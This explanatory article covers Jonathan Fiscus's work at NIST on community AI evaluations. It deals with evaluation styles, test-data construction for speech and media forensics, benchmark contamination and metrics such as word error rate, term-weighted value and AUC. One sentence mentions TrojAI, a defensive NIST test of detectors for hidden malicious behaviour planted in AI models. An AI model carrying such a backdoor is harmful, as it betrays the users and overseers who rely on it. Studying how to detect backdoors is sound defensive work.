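# Jonathan Fiscus on measuring AI: community evaluations, metrics and test data

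## Fiscus's work at NIST and the community evaluation model

Jonathan Fiscus is a computer scientist who for decades designed tests of artificial intelligence at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory. NIST began testing AI in the late 1960s, with automated fingerprint identification, and had run hundreds of evaluations of thousands of systems by the time it published *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation* (2021). Its current web page, *SI measurement and evaluation*, uses "super intelligence" in most places where NIST used to write "AI", so the term now also covers the fingerprint matchers of the 1960s.

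Fiscus first worked on speech, and from around 1990 he worked on benchmark tests of programs that turn recorded speech into text. NIST's Speech Group, which began in the 1980s and later became the Multimedia Language Technologies Group, ran such tests. His later papers deal with video search, the detection of events and activities in video, and media forensics, which is the detection of manipulated images and footage. In 2024 NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* listed him as evaluation and model testing lead of ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), a research programme that tests AI applications with scripted prompts, red teamers and ordinary users.

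Fiscus did most of this work with others. NIST lists 101 publications by him, and most have several authors; a 2019 paper on datasets for media forensics has ten. Only his name appears on a 1997 paper on combining speech recognisers, a May 2022 talk listed by title in NIST's *AI Metrology Colloquia Series* ("The Activities in Extended Video Evaluations: A Case Study in AI Metrology"), and slides from an ARIA workshop in November 2024. The slides, *ARIA Community Building*, carry a notice that the views in them are the author's and not NIST's official position. The method described below is therefore mainly NIST's, and Fiscus helped to build and run it over about thirty years.

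### The evaluation cycle

That method is the common-task evaluation, in which many teams run their systems on the same task and test data, and the organiser scores them all by the same rules. At a NIST workshop on AI measurement in June 2021, Mark Przybocki of NIST described it as a repeating cycle of planning, data, evaluation and workshop. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation Workshop Summary* records this outline, and other NIST documents describe who does what.

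In the planning stage the organiser defines the task and chooses the metric, which NIST's 2021 document loosely defines as a mathematical function from a system's possible outputs to numbers or categories. A sponsor often has a need in mind. For example, NIST developed the Activities in Extended Video tests for a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services (NIST, *Activities in Extended Videos Evaluation* page). The organiser records the decisions in an evaluation plan that every team can read beforehand. In *NIST Language Technology Evaluation Cookbook* (2004), Martin, Garofolo and five colleagues, including Fiscus and Przybocki, described the elements of such plans and the pitfalls they had met. Researchers who will later enter the test often help with the planning. Soboroff and colleagues, another NIST group, found in *Evaluating Multimedia and Language Tasks*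 (2020) that when technology researchers work on the datasets and metrics themselves, the technology can advance together with people's understanding of what it can do.

Next the organiser collects the data, or pays someone to, and divides it. FERET, NIST's early face recognition test, used the usual split. Researchers received one part to develop their algorithms, and NIST sequestered the other, never releasing it to the teams, and used it for supervised testing. Somebody also has to prepare the reference, the answer that counts as correct, such as a human transcript of a recording.

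Then the teams submit their systems' outputs, or the systems themselves, and NIST scores them. In a question-and-answer sheet for ARIA, NIST (2024) described itself as a neutral party that tests only what the owner submits, and said its evaluations are open to anyone who can follow the rules. The cycle typically closes with a participants-only workshop, where teams discuss which new approaches look promising. The results are made public at a level of detail that NIST sets in advance.

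Competitors have practical reasons to join. A shared evaluation shows a company how its product compares with rivals' on the same material under the same conditions, which it cannot learn from internal testing. The company also gets a task and a test set that it did not have to build, and a chance to adjust its system and submit again. ARIA teams can avoid the embarrassment of a public loss by entering anonymously, in which case each team learns its own standing and the public sees the scores without names. The sponsor benefits too. Ellen Voorhees of NIST said at the 2021 workshop that the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), NIST's long series of tests of search technology, had turned a fairly modest government investment into a much larger amount of research. All of these reasons come from the organiser, which needs entrants and funds.

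### Styles of evaluation

Przybocki listed six evaluation models that NIST uses: challenge problems, the honour system, system delivery, progress tests, ongoing leaderboards, and evaluations with human assessors or a human in the loop. The choice depends on how mature the technology is and on the goals of the test. The workshop summary doesn't define the six, but most are clear enough from their names and from NIST's own evaluations.

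A challenge problem suits a task for which good methods do not yet exist, when finding out whether anything works matters more than a precise ranking. In its 2018 Differential Privacy Synthetic Data Challenge, NIST asked entrants to invent or improve ways to remove personal details from a dataset while keeping it useful for analysis.

Once a task has settled, the organiser has to decide who runs the systems. Under an honour system, teams receive the test inputs without the reference, process them on their own machines and send back the outputs, on the understanding that they will not tune their systems to the test. This takes few resources and allows experimental software that would not run anywhere else, but it relies on good faith, and the inputs cannot be made secret again. Under system delivery, teams hand over working software and the organiser runs it on sequestered data. NIST does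 this in TrojAI, a test of programs that look for hidden malicious behaviour planted in AI models. System delivery requires more work from the entrants, so it suits software that is mature enough to install elsewhere, or data that cannot leave the organiser. It also guards against contamination, the presence of test items in a system's training data, and concern about this has kept the approach in use. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme of voluntary testing on blind, sequestered data, at first for models that analyse images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026).

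A progress test reuses the same unseen data in successive rounds, so a better score reflects a better system and not an easier test. This lets managers of multi-year programmes track progress. An ongoing leaderboard accepts entries at any time, which suits fields that change too quickly for annual tests. The Open Media Forensics Challenge, which Fiscus and seven co-authors described in a 2021 report for NIST, was an ongoing leaderboard. However, a team that submits to a leaderboard often enough can use the scores alone to tune its system to the hidden data. Evaluations can also combine styles, as TrojAI does with a leaderboard and system delivery.

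Evaluations use human assessors when nobody can write down the right answers beforehand. In TREC, assessors judge whether documents are relevant to a query. Because no one can read millions of documents, they judge a pool of those that the competing systems ranked highest, so the entrants help build the test collection.

### ROVER and the use of shared outputs

The clearest benefit of shared results in Fiscus's own work is ROVER (Recognizer Output Voting Error Reduction). It started from NIST's 1997 benchmark of conversational speech recognition. The two best entries, from BBN and Carnegie Mellon University, had word error rates (wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words in the reference) of 44.9% and 45.1%, a statistical tie. But some of their mistakes were different. In *A Post-Processing System to Yield Reduced Word Error Rates*, Fiscus (1997) counted 5,919 stretches of speech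 containing errors. Only BBN was wrong in 738 of these, and only Carnegie Mellon in 755. A method that could tell which system was right could therefore correct almost 1,500 stretches.

ROVER first lines the transcripts up. It takes one as a base and aligns a second to it with the procedure NIST already used for scoring, which finds the cheapest way of matching two strings of words by substitution, insertion and deletion. It merges the two, aligns a third transcript to the result, and so on. The product is a row of slots, each with the words that the different recognisers proposed for that moment, or a blank where a recogniser proposed none. Then ROVER votes, slot by slot. A word *w* in slot *i* gets the score

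score(*w*, *i*) = α · *N*(*w*, *i*) / *N*ₛ + (1 − α) · *C*(*w*, *i*)

where *N*(*w*, *i*) is the number of recognisers that proposed the word, *N*ₛ the number of recognisers in all, and *C*(*w*, *i*) the average or the highest confidence that they attached to it. The weight α settles how much a head count matters against confidence. Suppose three of five systems propose "their" with an average confidence of 0.5 and two propose "there" with 0.9. With α at 0.2, the value Fiscus found best for average confidence, "their" scores 0.52 and "there" 0.80, so the surer minority wins. Blanks have no confidence of their own, and Fiscus set a value for them, along with α, by searching for the lowest error rate on data from the previous year's test.

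The five 1997 entries had error rates between 44.9% and 50.2%. Combining them by highest confidence lowered the rate to 39.4%, about one-eighth fewer errors than the best single system. Voting on word counts alone (α = 1) gave 39.7%. On the 1996 data, with three recognisers, the same method lowered the best rate only from 44.5% to 43.5%, partly because ROVER broke 5,320 ties at random in roughly 30,000 words. The two years used different recordings, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that voting worked better with more systems.

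No single laboratory could easily have done this, because none had its rivals' transcripts. NIST had all of them for the same audio, and its 1996 rules had required entrants to attach a confidence score to every word. Fiscus thanked the sites for their results at the end of the paper. He also described ROVER's limits: a system that is alone in being correct can be outvoted, the vote on each word ignores the words on either side, and the order in which transcripts are merged affects the result. Users must also run five recognisers instead of one, and word error rate does not measure that extra computation.

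### Fiscus's remarks at the 2021 workshop

Fiscus spoke on lessons from past evaluations at NIST's *AI Measurement and Evaluation Workshop*, where Przybocki described the cycle. His panel was scheduled for half an hour, with a moderator and six speakers, so he can have spoken for only a few minutes. NIST's page for the recording, *AI Measurement and Evaluation Workshop June 15*, has no transcript, and NIST links no slides under his name. The only written record of his talk is a short paragraph in which NIST paraphrases it.

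In that paraphrase, the most striking lesson was that new technologies often need new evaluation protocols, and that inventing them takes a community. One example from his own work is a 2006 paper with three co-authors, listed in the ACL Anthology under *Jonathan G. Fiscus*, on scoring speech recognisers when several people talk at once, where matching one transcript to one reference is not enough. Fiscus made the point about community himself in the 2024 slides, writing that ARIA "requires input from all stakeholders in the AI life cycle" and inviting outsiders to help design its scenarios, annotations and questionnaires as well as to submit models.

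He also advised starting with a small, solvable problem and scaling it up as the technology improves, which he said evaluators had done many times. In the discussion afterwards, a panellist whom NIST does not name explained that the organisers of one test had to reduce their task to a "stark abstraction" before anyone could make rapid progress, with the full complexity to return later. Early scores therefore measure performance on the simplified task, and a reader who takes them as results on the original problem will overrate the systems.

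Fiscus also said that accuracy does not imply understanding. He made a separate point, learned from a test of event detection in video, that big data does not mean understanding either. It is unclear how strongly he meant the remark about accuracy, because NIST's overview of the panel has the milder wording that accuracy does not "always" imply understanding. It is also unclear whether he meant the system's understanding of a video or the researchers' understanding of why the system succeeds. On either reading, a high score is not a reason to stop investigating.

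### Whether shared benchmarks narrow research

A widely adopted test can narrow a field's research. When every paper reports the same metric on the same dataset, work that improves the score is easy to publish, and work on anything else is hard to compare. In speech recognition, *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), a comparison of more than 60 recognisers, found that evaluation still focused on short English clips and seldom reported processing speed. *Loquacious Set* (2025), which proposed a more varied replacement for LibriSpeech, noted that error rates on that popular benchmark of clean read speech are now close to zero. A benchmark with such low error rates can no longer be used to tell good systems apart, and its results have little bearing on noisy rooms or unscripted talk.

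Neither the 2021 summary nor the 2024 slides contain an answer from Fiscus to this objection. The closest he comes is in a paper written with two NIST colleagues. *Measurements in Support of Research Accomplishments* (Pallett, Garofolo and Fiscus, 2000) describes how NIST's tests on broadcast news began with word error rate, then expanded to searching the news and to detecting and tracking topics in it. The organiser changes the task as systems improve. A list of speech tests from NIST (2007), last updated in 2008, supports this. Broadcast news recognition ran from 1996 to 1999, spoken document retrieval from 1997 to 2000, and conversational telephone recognition from 1997 to 2001. Later tests included one for richer transcripts in 2003 and one for finding spoken terms in 2006.

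This is a fair reply for evaluations that somebody runs. LibriSpeech, by contrast, is a fixed public dataset that no organiser can withdraw from use. The ROVER result also supports the reply, because the entrants' full outputs showed how two systems with nearly equal scores differed. But a field that follows the organiser's next task is still narrowed, now by the judgement of the organiser and its sponsors. The dates in NIST's list do not show whether a test ended because systems had outgrown it or because funding had run out. NIST wrote in 2021 that no single metric could meaningfully measure all of AI, and Przybocki made a similar point about single numbers to GovCIO Media & Research, in *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. Changing the task also takes time, and one of the 2021 panellists warned that new models were already arriving faster than anyone could develop adequate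 evaluations for them.

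## Defining the task and building the test data

A new task usually needs new test data. The organiser narrows the task until a program can score it, samples material, prepares the reference, decides what to withhold from the teams, and plans how to reuse the data. Cost limits all of these choices. In slides on shared data, NIST says that research groups used to build their own document collections, each with its own bugs and none with more than about 10,000 documents. In 1991 DARPA, the US defence research agency, asked NIST for a collection of around a million documents. To share the work of building it, NIST proposed an open series of workshops, which became TREC.

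### Narrowing the task

The question "Is this photograph genuine?" is too vague to score, because editors crop and brighten many of the photographs they publish, and few people would call the results fakes. NIST asked narrower questions in the media-forensics tests it ran for DARPA from 2017 to 2020: whether anyone had altered an image and where, whether it contained a piece of another image, whether a particular camera took it, and which earlier images it came from.

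NIST also started small, with easy material, as Fiscus later recommended in his 2021 remarks. As Guan, Delgado and colleagues (2021) explain in *User Guide for NIST Media Forensic Challenge (MFC) Datasets*, which Fiscus co-wrote, each altered image in the 2016 trial set had one main edit. The editor had copied an object within the picture, removed one, or pasted one in from elsewhere. By 2019 the images included the work of generative adversarial networks, an early type of AI image generator. In 2020 NIST added special studies of compression and of "social media laundering", in which a platform's processing can hide the traces of editing. A real forger may make a dozen edits to an image, but a good score on the 2016 set showed only that a system could find a single one.

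### Sampling speech from two periods

A test can use only a small part of the relevant material, so the organiser has to choose which part. Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues (1998), in *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results*, describe a DARPA-sponsored test of programs that transcribe news broadcasts. NIST selected the recordings by statistical sampling, as it had in 1997, rather than choosing excerpts that seemed clear or interesting. The choice of excerpts can affect the scores because news broadcasts mix anchors in a quiet studio with telephone interviews and reporters on noisy streets, and the programs transcribe the anchors much more accurately.

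The two test sets were about an hour and a half each, one from the same period as the 1997 test and the other from a more recent period. A recogniser chooses between similar-sounding words partly by how often they occur in the text it learned from, and it may have no entry for a name that is new to the news. It can therefore do well on a period its developers know but make more errors on coverage of the next election or war. With a single test set, the developers could not tell whether a lower error rate came from better recognition of speech or from familiarity with that period's news. A gap between the scores on two sets suggests familiarity, although the newer recordings may simply be noisier. Similar scores suggest that the improvement will hold for later broadcasts.

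The lowest word error rate fell from 16.2% in 1997 to 13.5% in 1998, a reduction of one-sixth. The comparison is fair only if the two years' recordings were about equally hard. Suppose a recogniser gets 10% of the words wrong in studio speech and 30% in everything else. Its error rate is 16% on a test with 70% studio speech and 14% on a test with 80%. The same program would seem to have improved by two points, most of the 2.7-point drop between 1997 and 1998. Statistical selection and a shared period make such a shift less likely, but the surest check is to run old and new systems on the same recordings.

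The 1998 test also had a category for systems that took less than ten times the recording's length to run. The best of these had an error rate of 16.1%, almost the same as the best 1997 system with no limit on computing. If the recordings were similar, a year's work had greatly reduced the computing needed for that accuracy.

### Creating the reference for forged images

Someone can transcribe a speech recording long after the broadcast, but even an expert often cannot tell from a finished image whether anyone altered it, let alone list the steps. NIST therefore needed a record that began before the first edit. Robertson, Guan and colleagues, including Fiscus, found in *Manipulation Data Collection and Annotation Tool for Media Forensics* (2019) that earlier forensic datasets had too little detail to provide references for different kinds of detector.

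It called this record a manipulation journal. Two partners, PAR Government and the University of Colorado Denver, collected original images and videos, and expert editors altered them with ordinary software such as Photoshop. A program called the Journaling Tool saved the picture after each step, along with the operation that produced it. In an example from Guan and colleagues, the editor pastes a polar bear into a scene and duplicates an umbrella. The journal links the original to the final picture through every version in between, and includes the photograph that supplied the bear. The tool also produces a mask, an image of the same size that marks the altered pixels. From 2018 the mask had a separate layer for each operation.

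The layers let NIST score one kind of edit at a time. A detector built to find duplicated regions will miss the polar bear, so it scores poorly on a test of all edits. NIST can score it on duplicated regions alone to learn whether it works as its developers intended.

NIST also kept the people who built detectors away from the people who made the forgeries. Developers could give advice but could not supply test data, since they might have made the forgeries too simple or tuned their systems to edits they knew were coming. Journals made by hand are expensive, so NIST's partners also used software to generate forgeries automatically from 2017 and to extend the human editors' journals from 2018. The open test sets grew as follows, according to Guan and colleagues:

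| Year | Test images | Image journals | Test videos | Video journals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about 4,000 | 406 | 360 | 45 |
| 2018 | about 17,000 | 758 | 1,028 | 113 |
| 2019 | about 16,000 | 1,383 | 1,530 | 163 |

The 2019 set had slightly fewer images than the 2018 set but almost twice as many journals. Several test images can come from one journal and share much of its history, so the number of journals is probably a better measure of a set's variety than the number of images. For the task of tracing an image's sources, NIST also supplied a pool of one million images to search in 2017 and two million in 2019.

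After 2020, NIST opened the tests to the public as the Open Media Forensics Challenge (OpenMFC). Guan, Lee and colleagues (2021) report in *Open Media Forensics Challenge (OpenMFC) 2020-2021* that 56 participants registered and 194 researchers received data in the 2020–2021 round. By 2022, NIST had tasks on altered media, deepfakes and steganography (hiding messages inside files such as images).

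### Withholding and reusing data

Each year from 2017, NIST released one test set and sequestered others. Teams worked on the open set under an honour system and delivered packaged software for the sequestered sets.

NIST could then check whether progress on the open data carried over to other data. After it released the open 2017 images, the best detection score rose from 0.69 to 0.82 on those images and from 0.70 to 0.86 on the sequestered ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The teams had not seen the sequestered images, so memorised answers cannot explain the rise on them. However, the same partners had made both sets, and the detectors may have learned those partners' habits. By contrast, in a deepfake detection contest run by Facebook AI (2020), teams ranked differently on hidden test data than on the public leaderboard.

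An organiser who wants to compare results across years has to plan for it before the first round. For TRECVID, its series of tests on video search and analysis, NIST kept 20 "progress" queries fixed from 2019 and gave them to teams in 2021 along with 20 new ones. The 1997 and 1998 speech tests had no such fixed part. But old data can stop resembling the real task. A participant in NIST's 2021 workshop gave the example of using text from the 1920s to analyse the everyday speech of 2020.

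### Big data and understanding

The biggest lesson in Fiscus's 2021 remarks came from multimedia event detection, a TRECVID task that ran from 2010 to 2017. Teams received a description of an event, such as a birthday party or someone changing a tyre, often with example videos. Their systems searched a collection of internet videos and scored each one by how likely it was to show the event. The task was hard because the videos varied widely in style, quality and language, and two birthday parties can look very different. NIST used up to 8,000 hours of video in the task. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *HAVIC MED Novel 1 Test*, a set made for the 2015 round, has about 3,800 hours, which would take a person more than 15 months to watch at eight hours a day.

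In NIST's paraphrase, Fiscus said that big data and understanding "are inversely related". He may have meant that failures are hard to diagnose in large collections. If a system finds birthday parties by the sound of singing, for example, nobody could tell this from its score, and nobody can watch thousands of hours of video to find out. The warning is sound, but the media-forensics data suggests that missing records are a bigger problem than size. Those sets were also large, yet NIST could find out which edits a detector missed because it had a journal for each forgery. The panel saw building large enough test collections as a key challenge, so its members evidently thought size had some use.

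Taken literally, the remark is a much broader claim that more data leads to less understanding. If "understanding" means a system's ability to handle new problems, progress since 2021 is strong evidence against this. Developers have trained models on far more text and images than any 2021 evaluation contained, and the models have become much better at problems they have not seen. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which got the right final answer to 49. Larger datasets were not the only cause, since computing power and training methods also improved, but if more data reduced understanding, we would expect the opposite trend.

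The broad claim is more plausible if it is about people's understanding of the systems, since researchers still cannot fully explain how the largest models reach their answers. But this may be due to the models' size and design, and nobody has shown that the same model would be easier to explain if it had learned from less data. Fiscus then said that researchers should solve small problems to get better technology. This is still good advice for building a test, but it has proved a poor forecast of where better technology would come from, because much of the progress since then has come from general models trained on very broad data.

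### Contamination and web-scale training

Broad training data causes another problem for evaluators, the contamination of training data with test items. In the 1990s a speech team trained its recogniser on a known list of recordings, so an organiser could keep the test recordings off that list. The developer of a large language model collects text from much of the public web and cannot read it all. Once a test is online, its questions and answers spread to forums, code repositories and research papers, where a later crawl may collect them. Developers can search for exact copies and delete them, but they can easily miss translated or reworded items. An honour system also offers less protection here, since a team can break the rules without knowing it. NIST's summary of Fiscus's 2021 remarks does not cover contamination in language models.

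SWE-bench Verified shows how a respected benchmark can fail in this way. It has 500 problems from public software projects. A model receives a project's code and a bug report and has to write a fix, which the organiser checks with automated tests. Epoch AI (2026) reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Contamination raises scores and faulty tests lower them, so a score could be too high or too low.

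Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, had already measured signs of memorisation. They gave models only the report of a fault, without the code, and asked which file contained it. The best result was 76% on SWE-bench Verified and 53% on projects outside the benchmark. A model that has never seen a project should find it hard to name the right file, so the gap suggests that models remembered something. It does not establish that they remembered the repairs, because the benchmark's projects are popular and a model may know how their files are organised from general training data. The 53% also shows how much a model can guess from the report alone.

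### The cost of clean data

Sequestered data gives the strongest protection because crawlers cannot collect unpublished data. However, the organiser must run every system itself, and the developer has to hand over its model or trust the organiser with access to it. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the test questions have to be sent there and are then no longer fully sequestered. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from finding mistakes in the reference, whereas they could examine SWE-bench Verified's tests because those were public. Such mistakes are common enough to matter. In *TheoPhysEval*, several answers first marked wrong turned out to be right because the human solutions contained errors.

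The organiser can instead collect new material after a model's training has ended. The more recent recordings in the 1998 speech test served a similar purpose. The organiser can publish new data for anyone to check, but it stays clean only until the next model is trained. The organiser then has to pay for collection and labelling again, which for forged images with full journals means hiring expert editors every year. Each new set may also be easier or harder than the last.

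The organiser can spread this cost by rotating the test items, which means retiring and publishing some in each round, adding new ones and keeping the rest fixed for comparison, much as TRECVID did with its two groups of 20 queries. But the fixed items become more exposed with each round, and if there are only 20, a few unusual ones can shift the average. For a comparison over several years, a sequestered core with a rotating public part seems the best compromise, provided someone will pay to maintain both.

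### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

NIST chose sequestration for the AI Technology Evaluation, the voluntary testing programme it launched in July 2026. In the programme's overview, NIST (2026) divides the work between data providers and model providers. Data providers supply a task and an original dataset that others cannot access, and receive measurements of leading models on it. Model providers submit the models. This moves much of the cost of collection to organisations that already have unusual data and want to know which model works on it. In its *FAQs*, NIST promises to protect both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that is not secret.

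The programme began with three tests and results from one example model. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists 641 trials on the control of quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures that can hold single electrons), 10,000 on human genome variants, and 3,000 on recognising public safety events in images. The event test is similar to multimedia event detection but smaller, with images instead of thousands of hours of video. NIST describes the tasks as tests of basic abilities and plans to add harder ones as models improve. That resembles Fiscus's advice to start small, but NIST does not name him in its documents on the programme.

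NIST hopes to have hundreds of tests eventually. For now, it warns against expecting results on these tasks to carry over to new data and tasks. Keeping its own copy of the data private also cannot rule out every form of contamination, because NIST depends on the provider to know whether the images, or very similar ones, were ever published elsewhere.

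## Choosing a metric and testing whether a difference is real

Once the organiser has a task and test data, it needs a metric to turn each system's output into a score. Two metrics can rank the same systems differently, so the choice should depend on how people will use a system and which mistakes would harm them most. Fiscus worked on evaluations of speech transcription, searches for spoken words and detectors for altered images, and each needed its own metric. The organiser must also check whether a gap between two scores could be due to chance.

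### Word error rate

The usual metric for speech recognition is word error rate:

WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

Here *S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and *N* is the number of words in the reference. Suppose someone says "the model was tested on new data" and the recogniser outputs "the model tested on a new date". It deleted "was", inserted "a" and substituted "date" for "data". Three errors over seven reference words give an error rate of 42.9%. The rate can exceed 100% if the recogniser inserts enough extra words.

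The scoring program has to align the two transcripts before it can count errors, and it uses the same alignment procedure as ROVER. *Multiple Dimension Levenshtein Edit Distance Calculations for Evaluating Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Fiscus, Ajot and colleagues, 2006) describes how NIST's program does this. The program fills in a table with the words of one transcript along the side and those of the other along the top. Each cell holds the lowest total penalty for aligning the two transcripts up to that point, where a match adds 0, an insertion or deletion 3, and a substitution 4. The program then traces the path with the lowest penalty back through the table. Because a substitution adds less than an insertion plus a deletion, "date" for "data" counts as one error instead of two.

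The formula gives every word the same weight. In the example, the missing "was" does no harm, but "date" changes the meaning. Dropping "not" from a doctor's instructions counts the same as dropping "the". NIST excuses some trivial errors. Its *OpenKWS13 Keyword Search Evaluation Plan* (2013), for example, let recognisers leave out hesitations without penalty, but no rule in the plan makes a serious error count for more. Word error rate therefore suits people who need a complete transcript, but is a weaker guide for those who mainly need correct names and numbers.

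### Overlapping speakers

A table with two transcripts cannot handle two people talking at once, because a single reference would have to put their words in one order, and there may be no correct order. For years NIST and the research teams agreed to leave such passages out of the score. This made little difference for news broadcasts, but people in meetings often interrupt each other. In a 2005 test, 51% of the conference-room material had overlapping speech, and the old rule would have excluded all of it.

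Fiscus and colleagues gave each speaker a separate reference transcript and added a dimension to the table for each one. The program can match a word in the output to any speaker, as long as it keeps each speaker's words in order. Suppose one person says "send it Monday" while another says "no, Tuesday", and the recogniser writes "send no it Tuesday Monday". All five words match. If a single reference had listed the first speaker's words before the second's, the program would have counted errors even though every word was right.

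This matching ignores who said what, and Fiscus and colleagues acknowledge that this gives the systems an advantage. NIST accepted it because recognisers at the time produced one stream of words without speaker names. The larger problem was the amount of computation. If every transcript has 20 words, the table has 400 cells for one speaker and 64 million for five. Fiscus's team reduced the work by ruling out alignments that made no sense, such as one output word matched to two speakers. They could then score passages with up to five simultaneous speakers, which made up 98% of the test, in about two hours.

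One system, from the research institutes ICSI and SRI, had an error rate of 30.2% where at most one person was speaking. The rate rose to 38.9% with two speakers and 50.4% with five. Under the old rule, only the 30.2% would have counted. The rates for overlapping speech are probably too low for anyone who needs to know who said what, since the scoring program did not penalise the system for assigning a word to the wrong speaker.

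### Term-weighted value

Someone searching an archive for a name does not need a full transcript. NIST ran the Spoken Term Detection evaluation for this use in 2006, with ten participants and audio in Arabic, English and Mandarin. Fiscus, Ajot and colleagues (2007) explain in *Results of the 2006 Spoken Term Detection Evaluation* that a system had to quickly find a term, meaning a word or a sequence of consecutive words, in a large and varied collection.

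A search system can miss an occurrence or raise a false alarm, and it usually reduces one kind of error by making more of the other. NIST combined them in a metric called term-weighted value:

TWV = 1 − average over terms of (*P*ₘᵢₛₛ + 999.9 · *P*ꜰᴀ)

*P*ₘᵢₛₛ is the share of a term's occurrences that the system missed. *P*ꜰᴀ is the number of false alarms divided by the number of chances to make one. Continuous audio has no natural number of chances, so NIST counts one per second of speech, minus the number of true occurrences, a choice it called somewhat arbitrary in its 2013 plan. In the same plan, NIST set the cost of a false alarm at one-tenth of the value of a correct detection and the prior probability of a term at 1 in 10,000, which gives 0.1 × (10,000 − 1) = 999.9.

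If a term occurs ten times in ten hours (36,000 seconds) of speech, and a system misses two occurrences and raises three false alarms, the miss probability is 2/10 = 0.2. The false-alarm probability is 3/35,990, or about 0.000083, which becomes 0.083 after weighting. The value for this term is 1 − 0.2 − 0.083, or about 0.72. Each miss lowers the value by 0.1 and each false alarm by about 0.028, so finding one more occurrence improves the value only if it adds at most three false alarms.

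The average gives each term equal weight, however often people say it. If a name occurs only once and the system misses it, the miss probability for that name is 1, which counts as much as missing all ten occurrences of the more common term. An investigator looking for a single mention of a suspect may want this weighting. A company that counts how often its customers say "refund" would do better with a metric that weights each occurrence equally.

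Entrants designed their systems around this choice. BBN, which had the best score on English telephone speech (0.83), set a separate threshold for each term. Miller, Kleber and colleagues (2007), in *Rapid and Accurate Spoken Term Detection*, derive the threshold from the metric. By their formula, if a word is expected to occur once in three hours of audio, a system should report a possible match when the chance that it is correct is above about 8%. If the word is expected to occur 100 times, the chance should be above 90%. BBN's system would even report its single best guess for a rare term when that guess was very unlikely to be right. This was sensible under NIST's rules, but a user less tolerant of false alarms would want a different setting.

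The score has no lower limit. A perfect system scores 1 and a system that reports nothing scores 0, but one with many false alarms can score below 0. *English STD 2006 Results*, a set of workshop slides by Fiscus, Ajot and Doddington (2006), lists scores of −2.71 on broadcast news and −6.19 on telephone speech for one team. The slides also give the highest score each system could have reached with the best single threshold. For that team it was 0, so a stricter threshold would have made its system no better than one that reports nothing. A joint entry from Stellenbosch and Brno universities scored 0.24 on broadcast news but could have reached 0.63, which suggests that its main problem was the threshold, not its ability to recognise the terms.

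A metric built around a use can still leave out part of that use. The official score covers only terms that occur in the recordings, because the miss probability of an absent term is undefined. If a user searches for a name that nobody said and gets 50 false alarms, the score doesn't change. The 2013 plan has a variant that includes these false alarms. The search terms also differed from those of ordinary use. NIST explains on its *Spoken Term Detection Portal* (2007) that it picked terms such as "grasshoppers" and "basketball camp" to test how systems handle the sound of words, not because users needed them.

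NIST set the trade-off differently for other tasks. For the 2011 round of multimedia event detection, NIST (2011) told teams to choose thresholds that made the miss probability 12.5 times the false-alarm probability, a ratio meant to suit a typical video search. At that ratio, a system that missed half of the videos showing an event would wrongly flag 4% of the videos that didn't show it.

### Detecting manipulated media

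Giving each type of error a single weight makes less sense when users' needs differ widely. A newspaper might be able to check warnings on one in ten photographs, but a social media company with millions of uploads a day could not. In the media-forensics tests, NIST therefore had systems give each image a confidence score and measured their performance at different thresholds.

If a user flags every image that the detector scores above a threshold, they catch some share of the altered images (the detection rate) and wrongly flag some share of the genuine ones (the false-alarm rate). Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold. The area under it (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen altered image scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one, so random guessing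 gives an AUC of 0.5. The curve also shows the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, which NIST set at 5%.

Lee, Yates and colleagues (2020), in *2018 Media Forensics Challenges (MFC18)*, which Fiscus co-wrote, report results from 17 teams on 3,265 altered and 14,156 other images. Four of the teams show how much the choice of metric matters:

| Team | AUC | Detection rate at 5% false alarms | Score for locating the edit |
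|---|---|---|---|
| T07 | 0.83 | 47% | 0.15 |
| T24 | 0.74 | 29% | 0.26 |
| T14 | 0.64 | 10% | 0.06 |
| T02 | 0.59 | 21% | 0.05 |

T07 had the best detector, with an AUC of 0.83, but at a 5% false alarm rate it missed more than half of the altered images. If a newsroom received 10,000 pictures, 100 of them altered, and the detector did as well as in the test, it would flag 47 altered pictures and 495 genuine ones. Only 9% of its warnings would be correct, which the AUC doesn't show.

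T14 had a higher AUC than T02, but T02 caught twice as many altered images at a 5% false-alarm rate. T02 is the better choice for a user who can tolerate few false alarms. For most practical decisions, the detection rate is more useful than the AUC, which also includes performance at false-alarm rates that almost nobody would accept. The AUC is still a reasonable summary when the organiser does not know who the users will be, and NIST kept it as the primary metric in 2022, alongside the detection rate at 5% false alarms.

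The last column shows how well each system marked the altered pixels, measured as the correlation between its mask and the reference mask, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relationship. T24 scored highest, although T07 was better at detection. The scores are low, yet they still overstate how well the systems would do in practice, because NIST used the best threshold for each mask and a real user would have no reference mask for finding it.

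Systems could also decline to judge an image. This is reasonable because, as Lee and colleagues explain, a detector of swapped faces may have nothing to examine in a picture without a face. But a system can look better than it is by declining the hard images. If it judges only 20 of 100 altered images and catches 18, its detection rate is 90% on the images it judged and 18% on all of them.

NIST's *Media Forensics Challenge 2019 Evaluation Plan* (2018) deals with this by reporting the share of images a system answered and its performance on both those images and the whole set. A declined image gets a confidence of 0 in the full score, so a declined forgery counts as a miss at any useful threshold. Teams also have to document how their systems decide which images to decline. The full score is more useful to someone with a single detector, while the score on answered images is more useful to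 someone who combines several specialised detectors, as long as the share answered is reported with it.

### Paired significance tests

Luck can also affect a ranking. In 2018, teams could submit several entries, and NIST reported each team's best. T12 submitted 27 for image detection. The more entries a team makes, the more likely it is that one does well on the particular test images by chance.

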